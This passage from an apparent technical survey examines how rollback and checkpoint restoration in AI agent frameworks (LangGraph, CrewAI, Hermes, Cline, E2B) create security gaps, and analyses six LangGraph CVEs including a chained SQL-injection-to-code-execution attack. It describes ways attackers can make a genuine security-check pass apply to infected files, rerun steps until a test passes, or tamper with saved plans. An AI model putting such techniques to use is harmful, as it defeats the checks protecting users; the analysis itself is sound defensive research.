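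To see how often agents create this situation, Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions. They ran each family three times on every action with each of four kinds of uncertain outcome, for 10,152 runs in all. The agents often sent an equivalent request again.

Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. A ledger outside the agent holds one record for each combination of an action and the user's confirmation of it. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record and no new permission. A use then passes through three stages:

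1. **Issued.** The ledger has recorded the approval, and the agent may use it.
2. **Prepared.** The ledger reserves the use just before the agent contacts the outside service. If several copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds.
3. **Committed.** The service has returned a receipt, and the use is spent.

If the agent crashes after the second stage, it resumes the same use with the same idempotency key. For an approval with a budget of *b* uses, Xu and colleagues prove that

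*N*(effects) ≤ *N*(admitted) ≤ *N*(issued) ≤ *b*,

where the three counts are the actions that actually happened, the uses that the ledger let through and the uses that it made available. The first inequality holds only if the outside service honours the key.

Xu and colleagues also tested a conventional server database with the same records and rules. It gave the same protection, so a developer can get that protection without adopting a new token format.

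### When to mark an approval as used

The system also has to decide when an approval is used up. Marking it as used only after the action succeeds leaves the same gap as paying before saving. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, uses up the permit before the tool runs and does not return it if the tool fails. The user may then have to approve the same action twice, which is a nuisance but safe. CapLease's "prepared" stage avoids the second request, provided the service recognises the key.

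If a system stores a user's confirmation and creates the agent's permission later, someone might use the confirmation twice. *AID-Guard* (2026) closes this gap by using up the confirmation and registering the permission in a single database transaction. An exact retry returns the original permission.

### When the record itself goes back in time

All of this assumes that the record of used approvals stays current. Zheng and colleagues recount a 2024 bug report in which it did not. A user of HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used system for storing passwords and keys, had created a snapshot of Vault with a single-use token. After Vault was restored from that snapshot, the token reappeared in the database, and the user could not revoke it.

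Zheng and colleagues cite the report as evidence that the pattern occurs in production systems, but it is a single report and doesn't describe an attack. The case also differs from the deletion example, where the employee rewound the agent while the approval service kept its current records. In Vault, the restore rewound the database that should have shown the token as used.

An outdated record can also cause a system to revoke access that is still needed. HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot* tells administrators to test restores on an isolated network, because the restored copy may try to revoke credentials that other systems are still using.

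CapLease does not solve this problem. Its proof requires a ledger that never rolls back, and Xu and colleagues treat a rollback as a failure of the trusted part of the system. Defences like Memoir can detect an outdated ledger, but few agent developers are likely to have them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, finds that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism and describes rollback as the least studied operation relative to its risk.

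A simpler rule is to give restored state no authority of its own. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) applies this rule to groups of agents that can replace or copy themselves. An operator may restore an earlier version of an agent that worked well, but that version needs a new authorization, and restoring it does not replenish any permissions or budgets the group has already used. The new authorization also lets the system leave out permissions that someone has withdrawn since the checkpoint.

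## Mismatched state after rollback in five agent frameworks

An agent relies on other conclusions besides approvals. It may have noted that a file passed its tests, that a mailbox is safe to experiment on, or that an email hasn't gone out yet. Each note is true of a particular file, service or event. A rollback can restore the note without restoring the thing it describes, or change the thing and leave the note in place.

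Wu and colleagues studied this problem in LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. Their central claim is that "correct rollback does not imply secure recovery". A framework can restore every item in a checkpoint exactly as saved and still leave the agent in an unsafe state, because the restored items are now combined with items from a different time.

### What a restored agent starts from

Wu and colleagues' model, introduced earlier, separates the parts that a checkpoint covers (*K*) from the agent's other parts and from the outside world (*W*). In slightly simplified notation, an agent that rolls back at time *t* resumes from

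*X̂* = ( {*sᵢ* : *Pᵢ* ∈ *K*} ⊕ {*ρⱼ* : *Pⱼ* ∉ *K*}, *W*ₜ ).

- *X̂* is the complete state after the rollback.
- *sᵢ* is the saved version of a part *Pᵢ* that the checkpoint covers.
- *ρⱼ* is whatever version the agent finds of a part *Pⱼ* that the checkpoint doesn't cover.
- ⊕ puts the two groups together.
- *W*ₜ is the outside world at the time of the rollback.

Suppose LangGraph saves a conversation at 10:00, just after the agent has verified an invoice. Someone changes the amount in the invoice file at 10:10, and the framework rolls back at 10:20. The conversation returns to its 10:00 version (an *s*). LangGraph doesn't save project files, so the invoice keeps the new amount (a *ρ*). The bank's records, part of *W*, stay as they were at 10:20. The agent now has a note that it verified the invoice, but the invoice contains an amount it never verified.

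Wu and colleagues call the missing requirement execution continuity. Everything relevant to security that survives a rollback must form a combination that a single uninterrupted run could have produced while following the workflow and its security rules. The invoice example breaks this requirement because no such run would pair that note with that amount. A rollback can also produce a state that looks normal but allows a step that should be impossible. For example, an agent may normally have an approved, unpaid invoice, but it should not pay that invoice if the bank has already moved the money.

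Ordinary testing can miss both problems. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent with two saved versions of a document, an older one that passed a required check and a newer one that failed it. A framework that always restores the newest checkpoint picks the failed version. The agent may then repair it and finish with a valid document, so a test of the final result passes. A test of the restore also passes, because the framework reproduced the failed version exactly. Zhang and Liu demonstrated this in 24 small file-editing tests. They supplied the rules for which versions were acceptable, so the tests show that such errors can stay hidden but not how often they occur.

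### Five kinds of mismatch

A checkpoint has *incomplete internal state* when it leaves out state the rest of the task depends on. For example, an agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that lists what to install on a server, and notes that it is valid. The manifest is in a temporary folder outside the recovery boundary. After a crash, the framework restores the note but rebuilds the folder from its original template, and the agent installs from an unchecked manifest.

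Here the missing part came back older than the note, but it can also be newer if it kept running through the rollback. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a fast sandbox snapshot system, gives the example of a program that still holds the contents of files in memory after a rollback has removed them from disk. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, found that the software running the model can also keep cached data from a conversation that the application has rolled back. Wu and colleagues did not test that layer.

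In an *inconsistent checkpoint*, the necessary parts are all present but come from different moments. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and notes that they passed. If the checkpoint pairs the conversation from after the tests with the files from before the fix, the restored agent may submit the faulty file as tested. Wu and colleagues detect this by tracing causes and checking that, if any saved part reflects an event, the other saved parts reflect every earlier event in them that led to it. The note depends on the fix, so a checkpoint that contains the note must also contain the fix.

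The consequences resemble those of the unchecked manifest, but the fix is different. A wider checkpoint would have included the manifest. In the bug example, the framework already saves both parts but needs to save and restore them together.

A *changed outside world* causes trouble even when the checkpoint is complete and consistent. Wu and colleagues define Γ(*s*, *W*) as 1 if the conclusions in a saved state *s* hold in the outside world *W*, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 when the framework saves the checkpoint, but may be 0 by the time of the rollback. For instance, an agent saves a list of current employees who should receive confidential documents. One leaves the company, and a later rollback restores the old list. A larger snapshot would not help, because the company's staff records are in a system the framework doesn't control.

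The mismatch can also arise after the restore, through a *different outcome on re-execution*. Suppose a release agent runs a random sample of a large test suite and one test finds a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the rollback it draws another sample, which omits that test, and releases the software. Both test runs were valid, but the rollback replaced an unfavourable result with a favourable one. Someone who can roll back repeatedly can rerun the step until they get the result they want. A conclusion from the original run, such as the approval of a plan, can also carry over into a new run where it no longer applies because the model has rewritten the plan.

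The double payments described earlier are cases of an *unrecorded external effect*, in which the action persists but the rollback erases the agent's record of it. Such effects can also cause harm without a repeated payment. For example, an agent might request a new access key from a cloud service and crash before recording the key's identifier. After the rollback, it requests and uses a second key. The first key still works, but the agent has no record of it and so will never revoke it.

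### A passed check and a live mailbox

Wu and colleagues demonstrated three of these mismatches from start to finish, including the double payment in LangGraph. The other two involved Hermes and Cline.

In the Hermes case, the agent removed malicious code from a software project, and a trusted security check passed the cleaned files. A rollback then restored the infected files. The passing result stayed in the agent's state, which the file checkpoint did not cover, and the agent released the infected project as verified.

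The security check had worked correctly, but the agent treated its result as true of the project when it was true of only one version. OpenClaw's developers had the same problem with approvals that named a script but not its contents. A similar fix should work here. The framework would store a hash of the checked files with the result and compare it with the hash of the current files before release. The restored files would have a different hash, so the agent would have to run the check again.

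A Hermes rollback undoes only the latest turn of the conversation, so conclusions from earlier turns can remain after the files they describe have been rolled back. According to Nous Research, a separate undo command rewinds the conversation without changing any files. When checkpoints are on, this command now lists the files that changed during the undone turns and refers the user to the rollback command. This alerts the user to the mismatch, although the list is only best-effort.

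In the Cline case, Wu and colleagues used a controlled mail service of their own, with a test mailbox and a live one. The service kept its own record of which mailbox was active and applied each request to that one. A rollback returned Cline's conversation to the point where the agent was about to set up forwarding for the test mailbox. The service had switched to the live mailbox after that point and the rollback did not switch it back, so the forwarding rule took effect on the live mailbox.

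The user had authorised the forwarding rule only for the test mailbox. If each request had specified its mailbox, the service could have applied the rule to the right one regardless of which was active. Many tools similarly rely on a current selection, such as an active account, a working directory or a default database. This is convenient in an uninterrupted session, but after a rollback the agent's record of the selection may not match the tool's.

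The evidence for inconsistent checkpoints and different outcomes on re-execution comes mainly from a larger measurement, where different outcomes were the most common mismatch. None of the three demonstrations covers either problem.

### Results from 1,735 runs

Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each framework. Of these, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line on problems in areas such as software engineering and system configuration. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved operating system commands, database queries and a simulated household.

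Four agents automated the analysis. The first carried out each task and recorded what happened. The second turned the recording into a list of events, with the versions of the data that each event used and produced. The third applied a rule for each type of mismatch to find possible cases, and the fourth restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from the run to test whether those cases occurred.

| Type of mismatch | What counted as a case | Runs affected | Share |
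|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | A part outside the checkpoint came back in a different version from the one it had when the framework saved | 1,166 | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The restored parts could not all belong to one moment | 489 | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | Something outside that the saved state depended on had changed | 198 | 11.4% |
| Different outcome on re-execution | Repeating the later steps gave a different result | 1,174 | 67.7% |
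| Unrecorded external effect | An effect persisted, but the restored agent had no record of it | 40 | 2.3% |

A single run could show several types. The frameworks differed widely:

| Runs affected, out of 347 | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 |
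| Different outcome on re-execution | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 |
| Unrecorded external effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

LangGraph and CrewAI save only the framework's own state, so in most of their runs the checkpoint left out files or programs that the run depended on. Neither framework had inconsistent checkpoints, because each saves all of its own state at a single point in the workflow.

Hermes and Cline also save project files, and had somewhat fewer cases of incomplete state. But they have to keep the files and the conversation in step, and in about 70% of their runs the two were restored to different moments. In Hermes this happens because a rollback undoes only one turn. In Cline it can happen because the user chooses to restore only the files, which Cline recommends when the conversation has been productive but the code changes broke something. That is often sensible, but the conversation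 may then describe tests of code that no longer exists. Cline can also restore both together, which would presumably lead to fewer mismatches, but Wu and colleagues give a single count for Cline that doesn't distinguish between these options.

### Why E2B had no internal mismatches

An E2B snapshot copies the sandbox's disk and memory at the same moment, so a restore returns every file and running program to its state at that moment. This is why E2B had no cases of incomplete internal state or inconsistent checkpoints.

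Wu and colleagues limit this result to state within the sandbox. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team, reports that agents commonly run outside the sandbox and send commands into it. Restoring the sandbox then leaves the conversation unchanged, so it could again contain a passing test result for files that have gone back to an earlier version.

The wide coverage also slows the agent. Wu and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call. *Crab* reports that an E2B snapshot adds more than four seconds, while the median turn in its Terminal-Bench recordings took 3.3 seconds. A developer who finds this too slow will take fewer snapshots, so each rollback will go further back and repeat more work.

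E2B still had 55 runs in which the outside world had changed and 175 in which re-execution gave a different outcome. A snapshot of one computer does not capture the state of other companies' services, and restoring it doesn't make a model repeat its choices.

### Zeros that depend on the test

The other zeros in the table are weaker evidence. Cline had no cases of a changed outside world in 347 runs, yet Wu and colleagues demonstrated this same mismatch with the live mailbox. The benchmark tasks for Cline evidently didn't produce the conditions for it, but a task that switched between two mailboxes did.

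CrewAI's zero for the same type may depend on when the framework saved. Wu and colleagues say that CrewAI made its checkpoints at the start of a task, before the agent relied on anything outside. But they also say it made them after each completed task, which CrewAI gives as the default. Both descriptions could be right if one task ended as the next began. In a longer workflow, however, earlier tasks could already have gathered outside information, which a checkpoint would then preserve. Developers can also set CrewAI to save after every model call, in the middle of a task.

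Wu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a security ranking, because the frameworks save checkpoints at different times. A checkpoint from early in a task leaves more steps to repeat than one from near the end, so the outcome has more chances to differ.

### What counted as relevant to security

The two largest counts, each about two-thirds of runs, depend on a broad definition of "security-relevant". Wu and colleagues gave a piece of state this label if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. By this standard, a missing software package that stops a program from compiling counts as a security failure. Most people would call that a reliability problem, and a fairly safe one, because the agent just gets stuck.

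The tests also did not establish harm. Internal state counted as incomplete if a relevant part came back in the wrong version, whether or not the agent then did anything wrong with it. An agent might notice the problem, for example by rerunning its tests before submitting its work.

*Crab* partly answers whether such mismatches spoil the work. Wu, Chang and colleagues took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had solved, interrupted each one once at a random point and tried several recovery methods. They first replayed the model's original responses, then repeated the tests with a live model that could react to what it found.

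| State restored after the interruption | Tasks solved with recorded responses | Tasks solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| None; the agent started the task again | 100% | 100% |

The live model repaired some of the damage when it had only the conversation, but it did worse than the recorded responses when it also had the files. Wu, Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent noticed some missing state and tried to correct it, which took the run further off course.

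Recovery also depends on the type of task. In their main tests, restoring the conversation and files led to a correct recovery in 28% of Terminal-Bench tasks with Claude Code and 42% with another agent, iFlow CLI. On SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix in existing software, the same method worked every time with SWE-agent. Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks often leave behind a running program that the agent will need later, which bug fixes rarely do. About 70% of Wu and colleagues' tasks came from Terminal-Bench, so they probably counted more cases of incomplete internal state than they would have in ordinary coding work.

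### How much agents vary without a rollback

Agents also vary from one run to the next without a rollback, so the count of different outcomes should be compared with that baseline. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail when the same model tried them twice at temperature zero. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of 100 database tasks from AgentBench. The result varied on 21 or 22 tasks with DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o, but on only 7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

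A small difference between runs can change the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero that matched for their first 93 tokens and then diverged. One inserted code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched more widely and solved the task.

Wu and colleagues' 67.7% is much higher than these rates, but it is based on a looser criterion, since a difference could count even if the task would have succeeded either way. They did not report how often the same tasks differed when started afresh, so the figure doesn't show how much of the variation is related to rollback.

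The definition of this mismatch also requires more than variation. Re-execution is dangerous when an approval or test result from the original path remains valid on the new one, or when someone can keep rolling back until they get the result they want. The count includes every run with a relevant difference, even if no approval or test result carried over, so it is better read as the share of runs in which this kind of attack might be possible.

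### One checkpoint, one model and few outside actions

Testing one random checkpoint per run could make the counts too low, because other checkpoints in the same run might have shown mismatches that the chosen one did not. It could also make them too high, because users don't choose at random and may avoid a mismatch by returning to a version they remember as working. An attacker who can influence when a failure happens would aim for the worst moment.

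All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-v4, so the counts could be quite different for other models used with these frameworks. Sonnet 4.5's steadier results in the database tests suggest that the rate of different outcomes would change most. Incomplete internal state should depend less on the model, because the framework determines what is saved, though a model that starts more background programs still puts more state at risk.

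DeepSeek-v4 also reconstructed the events for the analysis, which could have introduced errors, so Wu and colleagues inspected every tested recovery point by hand. Of the cases the automated system reported, 98.7% were correct, and it found 99.9% of the cases that existed. It raised roughly 40 false alarms for incomplete internal state and missed about four external effects. The manual check is good evidence that the system applied the definitions correctly, but it can't show whether the definitions identify real dangers.

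The 2.3% figure for unrecorded external effects is weak evidence about agents that handle money or messages, because most of the benchmark tasks worked on local files, test databases or a simulated house, with no outside service to change. The 96 workflows described earlier did act on the outside world, but Wu and colleagues forced a failure at the critical moment every time. Neither test therefore measures the rate for real payment agents.

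### Thirty cases turned into attacks

To test whether attackers could exploit the mismatches, Wu and colleagues sampled 30 of the confirmed cases and built an attack on each, assuming that the attacker had supplied some of the agent's instructions. All 30 attacks succeeded.

If the sample was random, this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 88%. But the 30 sampled cases are about 1% of the 3,067 in the table, and Wu and colleagues do not break the sample down by type or framework. If most of the sampled cases involved incomplete internal state, they would provide little evidence about cases where re-execution produces a different outcome.

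The assumption that the attacker can write part of the agent's instructions is also strong, and such an attacker may be able to do harm without any rollback. The rollback adds a way past a safeguard that the attacker can't tamper with. In the Hermes case, the attacker could neither alter the security check nor forge its result, and the infected files would have failed the check, but the rollback let a genuine pass apply to them.

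The 30 successes suggest that the mismatches are more than bookkeeping errors, but they don't mean that two-thirds of agent runs are open to attack. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exploitability depends on the application and on what the attacker can do. A mismatch in a simulated kitchen gives an attacker nothing to steal, while the same mismatch matters a great deal in an agent that publishes software or manages mail.

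### Saving the time instead of "now"

One cause of the mismatches is that agents write notes containing phrases whose meaning depends on when or where the agent reads them. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such phrases in the runs, the most common being "now" (222 uses), "current state" (178) and "this environment" (87). If an agent notes that a certificate is valid "now" and a rollback restores the note a week later, the word refers to a different day.

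They advise developers to save concrete values instead, such as the time, the object's identity and its version. "The scan passed" would become "the scan passed at 10:05 for version 14 of the project". This would have helped in the Hermes case, because the restored files would no longer have been version 14.

A concrete value can still be out of date. A list marked "employees on 3 March" is clearer than one marked "current employees", but it still includes the person who left on 5 March. The date gives the framework something to check, but the framework must still look up the staff records again before sending anything. Some tasks need the live value. For example, an agent that must pay at today's exchange rate should not restore last week's rate, even if it recorded that rate precisely.

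Vague plans have a similar effect on re-execution. Wu and colleagues found that restored agents often diverged because the saved state left several reasonable next steps open. It might not specify whether to inspect a file before changing it, what a correct result had to include, or which software was installed. They recommend saving these details to leave the agent fewer ways to continue. This seems likely to reduce the variation, but they did not measure how much. A very detailed plan could also cause problems if the outside world has changed and the agent needs to do something else.

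Better notes can't close the gap between an external effect and the record of it, so Wu and colleagues recommend idempotency keys, transactions or lasting records of completed actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several newer recovery systems for agents and similarly concludes that all of them still have to reconcile the agent's state with effects that have already reached outside services.

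For the parts that a framework does control, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a simple check. Each rollback would record which snapshots of the files, conversation and memory it restored, in a log that the agent cannot change. Ordinary code could then compare the snapshot identifiers and detect an incomplete restore without relying on a model's judgment. In Hermes, such a check could have shown that the files had gone back to before the scan while the conversation had not.

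## Tampered checkpoints in LangGraph's storage

The attacks described so far used checkpoints that the framework itself had saved. Six flaws in LangGraph's storage code, published between November 2025 and June 2026, could expose saved state or cause the code to load data from an attacker. In the worst cases, loading that data could run the attacker's code on the server.

### Why loading a checkpoint can run code

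A running program holds its data as objects, such as a message, a date or an invoice, but a database stores bytes. LangGraph converts the objects to bytes when it saves a checkpoint (serialization) and rebuilds them when it loads the checkpoint (deserialization).

The loader rebuilds a number or a piece of text by copying its value. For a more complex object, the bytes contain the name of a type and the values it needs, and the loader runs the code that builds an object of that type. If the loader accepts any name, whoever wrote the bytes chooses which code runs. That code runs before the model reads the checkpoint, so neither the model's instructions nor a later approval step can prevent it.

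The code runs with the framework's own permissions, which are often broad. The security company Check Point says an attacker on a LangGraph server could reach, among other things, the keys the agent uses to call models, its past conversations and the customer records it has handled.

LangGraph's standard serializer normally uses msgpack, a compact binary format, but it can also read JSON, a text format, and pickle, a Python format that can rebuild almost any object. Researchers found unsafe loading in all three formats.

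### Six published flaws

Each flaw affected every version of the package before the one listed as fixed.

| Flaw and publication date | What was at fault | What an attacker needed | Severity (0 to 10) | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439, 5 November 2025 | Deserialization (JSON) | An application that saved untrusted data in checkpoints | 7.4, high | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
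| CVE-2025-67644, 10 December 2025 | Database queries (SQLite) | Control over the names of search fields | 7.3, high | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022, 20 February 2026 | Database queries (Redis) | Control over search fields or values | 6.5, medium | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-27794, 25 February 2026 | Cache, through deserialization (pickle) | Write access to a cache that the developer had turned on | 6.6, medium | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
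| CVE-2026-28277, 5 March 2026 | Deserialization (msgpack) | Control over the bytes of a checkpoint | 6.8, medium | langgraph 1.0.10, with an optional setting |
| CVE-2026-48775, 16 June 2026 | Deserialization (JSON) | Write access to stored checkpoints | 6.8, medium | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

The earliest of the four deserialization flaws had the least demanding precondition. Before version 3.0.0, the serializer switched to JSON when it could not save something as msgpack, and the JSON loader could run functions named in the data. OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) explains that the application only had to save untrusted data as JSON. The attacker did not need database access. LangChain restricted the JSON loader to approved types and deprecated saving as JSON.

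The two query flaws concern searches of past checkpoints, which an application can filter by details such as the user or the step number. In its component for SQLite, a small database often kept in a single file, LangGraph copied the names of the search fields directly into the database query. Someone who controlled those names could therefore change the query, a long-known flaw called SQL injection. According to OSV's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), an attacker could use this to bypass rules that kept some users' checkpoints from others.

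NVD's *CVE-2026-27022 Detail* (2026) describes a similar mistake in the JavaScript package for Redis, another database. Kodem's *CVE-2026-27022* warns that a customer of a shared application could read other customers' conversations. The severity score includes this loss of confidentiality but no ability to change data. The Hacker News (2026) lists 1.0.1 as the fixed version, but NVD and Kodem both list 1.0.2.

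The cache flaw came from the same serializer, though it did not involve checkpoints. A cache keeps the results of completed steps so the framework can reuse them. OSV's *LangGraph* (2026) explains that the cache could load pickle data, a behavior LangChain has since turned off by default. Developers had to turn on the cache and choose which steps would use it, so most applications that never touched these settings were safe.

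CVE-2026-28277 affected msgpack, the format LangGraph uses for ordinary checkpoints. Three months later, LangChain had to tighten the JSON loader again. According to OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), the loader could still rebuild objects in ways that LangGraph no longer needed for new checkpoints. A minor drawback of removing these methods is that some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain data instead of the original objects.

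### Two flaws that worked together

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, June 2026), a report for Check Point's research group, showed that an attacker could combine two of these flaws to run code on a server. The SQLite query flaw let the attacker make the database return a checkpoint that nobody had stored. When LangGraph loaded this checkpoint, the msgpack flaw let the attacker run code.

The attack required three conditions:

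- The organisation ran LangGraph on its own servers with unpatched versions of both components.
- It stored checkpoints in SQLite.
- Its application let users search the checkpoint history with search fields they could control.

LangChain's managed hosting service, LangSmith Deployment, was not exposed. It stores checkpoints in PostgreSQL, a different database, and customers can't replace that component with the vulnerable one. Self-hosted applications that did not offer such a search could not be attacked this way either.

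Check Point says the chain also exposes Redis users, but the evidence for that is weaker. Porat demonstrates code execution only through SQLite, and NVD places the Redis flaw in a JavaScript package, whereas the unsafe msgpack loader is in Python. The published Redis advisory supports a leak of other users' data, which is serious enough to justify the update.

Porat notes that LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but that figure is a poor measure of how many servers were vulnerable. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, and many applications use another database or have no public search. Porat gives no count of servers that met all the conditions.

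### Disagreement over severity

LangChain calls CVE-2026-28277 and CVE-2026-48775 defence-in-depth issues, which matter only after another protection has failed. GCVE's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) reproduces LangChain's argument for the msgpack flaw, which is that an attacker must first be able to change stored checkpoints, and in most deployments that "already implies a serious incident". LangChain wrote in March that it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments.

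Porat's attack needed only a search that the application offered to its users. It did not require write access, and the false checkpoint never had to be in the store. The msgpack loader relied on every checkpoint it received being genuine, but a mistake in a separate component let a false one reach it.

LangChain is still largely right, because someone who can rewrite an agent's database can do great harm even if the loader is safe. Porat also agrees that the December fix for the query flaw breaks the attack chain, so LangChain's March statement was reasonable for installations that had applied the fix. Porat had reported both flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the query flaw within three weeks and released the msgpack changes about twelve weeks later. That order was sensible because the first fix closed the known attack route.

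LangChain's case for playing down the query flaw is less convincing. The company argues that users who can choose arbitrary search fields probably already have permission to query the checkpoint database. That may be true of an internal tool for administrators, but Kodem describes customer search pages as the most common way to reach the similar Redis flaw, and permission to search one's own conversations is much narrower than permission to run code on the server.

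Each flaw has its own severity score, so the scores don't reflect what an attacker could do by combining them. The 7.3 for the SQLite flaw is based on an attacker with local access, even though OSV's example of a vulnerable application is a web server. The 6.8 for the msgpack flaw is based on an attacker with high privileges. A flaw with the same effects that an ordinary user could exploit over the internet would score 8.8 on the same scale.

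Assessors also disagreed about individual flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23498* (2026) scored the msgpack flaw at 7.2 by assuming that an attack could come from any network, not just a neighbouring one. Zero Day Initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) scored the cache flaw at 8.1, while LangChain scored it at 6.6. The scores differ only because the two organisations made different assumptions about the privileges an attacker needs. Zero Day Initiative, whose researchers found the flaw, assumed none, which fits a cache that anyone on the network can write to without a password, while LangChain assumed high privileges, which fits a well-protected cache.

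None of these assessments reports a real attack. CISA's 6 March 2026 entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* lists no exploitation of the msgpack flaw. LangChain reported no evidence that attackers had exploited that flaw or CVE-2026-48775.

### Changing the plan instead of running code

An attacker who can alter a checkpoint can do harm without running code. They could change the payee in a saved plan, or the text of a message, using only ordinary data that any loader must accept. The agent would then carry out the altered task with its usual tools and permissions.

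Neither the published advisories on the six flaws nor Porat's report describes this happening, in an attack or in a test. The danger follows from what a checkpoint contains, but no one has measured how often such a change would succeed or someone would notice it.

This kind of tampering gives the attacker less power than code execution, because the agent's permissions and the checks made by outside services still apply. For example, an approval service with its own ledger would reject an approval it never issued. But the tampering could be harder to detect, since the server runs no unfamiliar program and the agent appears to be following its plan.

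An attacker has the most time to alter a checkpoint while a task is paused. According to LangChain, when a LangGraph agent stops to ask a person for input, the framework saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely. An approval request that someone answers on Monday may have been in the database since Friday. The safeguards described earlier, showing the request on a trusted display and binding the approval to the exact action, would limit what an altered checkpoint could achieve.

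### Allow-lists of object types

An allow-list names the types the loader may rebuild. It directly addresses unsafe deserialization, because stored bytes can no longer cause arbitrary code to run. LangGraph's strict mode accepts a built-in set of harmless types, such as dates, decimal numbers and file paths, and any types the developer adds. It can also derive many of the extra types from the data a workflow declares.

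Installing the fixed version does not turn on strict mode. By default, LangGraph still rebuilds types outside the list and only logs a warning. LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), the documentation for the 14 November release, describes this default and advises developers of new applications to restrict it. LangChain's *JsonPlusSerializer* warns that an attacker who can write to the checkpoint database may be able to run code. An organisation that has updated every package but not changed this setting is protected against Porat's route, but still has the underlying weakness in the msgpack loader.

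LangChain probably chose the permissive default to avoid breaking existing applications, many of which save custom types. According to the warning, a future version will block unregistered types. For now, the settings are easy to get wrong. A developer posting as sog, in *How to register type in langgraph*, tried to register a type through a setting that did not exist, and the warning kept appearing. Another forum post, *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, reports that LangGraph's development server ignored an allow-list in its configuration file and started normally even when the value was obviously invalid.

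GCVE describes two further gaps in the allow-list. LangGraph may skip the list, with a warning, for storage components that don't support it. Developers can also supply their own loading code, which may bypass it. Trying to load a harmless unregistered type would show whether the restriction works in a particular installation.

An allow-list does not protect against an altered plan, because text is always an allowed type. It also does not fix a query that shows users the wrong checkpoints. Keeping user input separate from the query's instructions fixes that problem, and Kodem also recommends accepting only a short list of search fields.

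### Write permissions and signatures

Restricting who can write to the checkpoint store reduces both kinds of tampering. A page that displays past conversations only needs to read them, so it should use a read-only database account. But the program that runs the agent must be able to write, so an attacker who controls it can write too. A read-only account would not have stopped Porat's attack either, because a read operation returned the false checkpoint.

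Signed or authenticated checkpoints would have covered that case. When the framework saves a checkpoint *c*, it uses a secret key *k* to compute a short message authentication code (MAC), *t* = MAC(*k*, *c*), and stores it with the checkpoint. Before rebuilding any objects, the loader recomputes the code and refuses the checkpoint if the result differs from *t*. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for a false checkpoint or an altered plan. The key must be stored outside the checkpoint database, or an attacker who takes over the database may also get the key.

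Signing checkpoints would not have prevented CVE-2025-64439, because the application itself saved the attacker's data and the framework would have signed that checkpoint like any other. An allow-list is therefore still necessary even when every checkpoint has a valid signature.

Encryption is separate from tamper detection, although the two are often combined. LangChain's Agent Server, which hosts agents, can encrypt checkpoint data with AES, a widely used standard. This keeps someone who copies the database from reading the checkpoints. Only some ways of using AES also detect changes, so developers who want protection against tampering need to confirm that theirs does.

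### A valid signature on an old checkpoint

The code *t* depends only on the key and the contents of the checkpoint, so it stays valid however old the checkpoint becomes. An attacker can therefore still cause a second payment by restoring the invoice task's approval checkpoint after the first payment.

Including the thread's identity in the signed data stops an attacker from moving a checkpoint into another conversation. An old checkpoint still has a valid sequence number, so to detect it the framework must compare that number with the latest one, stored where the attacker cannot roll it back. Memoir kept its record in protected memory. An agent framework could use a separate service with its own credentials, but tasks could then resume only when that service was working.

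Unlike those older systems, agents are supposed to let users return to old checkpoints, so a framework that rejected every checkpoint except the latest would disable undo. A framework could instead record each authorised rollback as a new event, with its own number and the ID of the chosen checkpoint. An old checkpoint that appeared without such a record would be suspect. This would catch an outsider who swaps checkpoints in the database, but not an employee who misuses authorised access to the rewind feature.

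Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a strict resume mode in LangGraph 1.2.20, released on 5 November 2026. The mode refuses outdated answers when a task is paused for human input, but the release notes describe no check on the age of the checkpoint itself.

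## Poisoned memory that survives cleanup or returns with a restore

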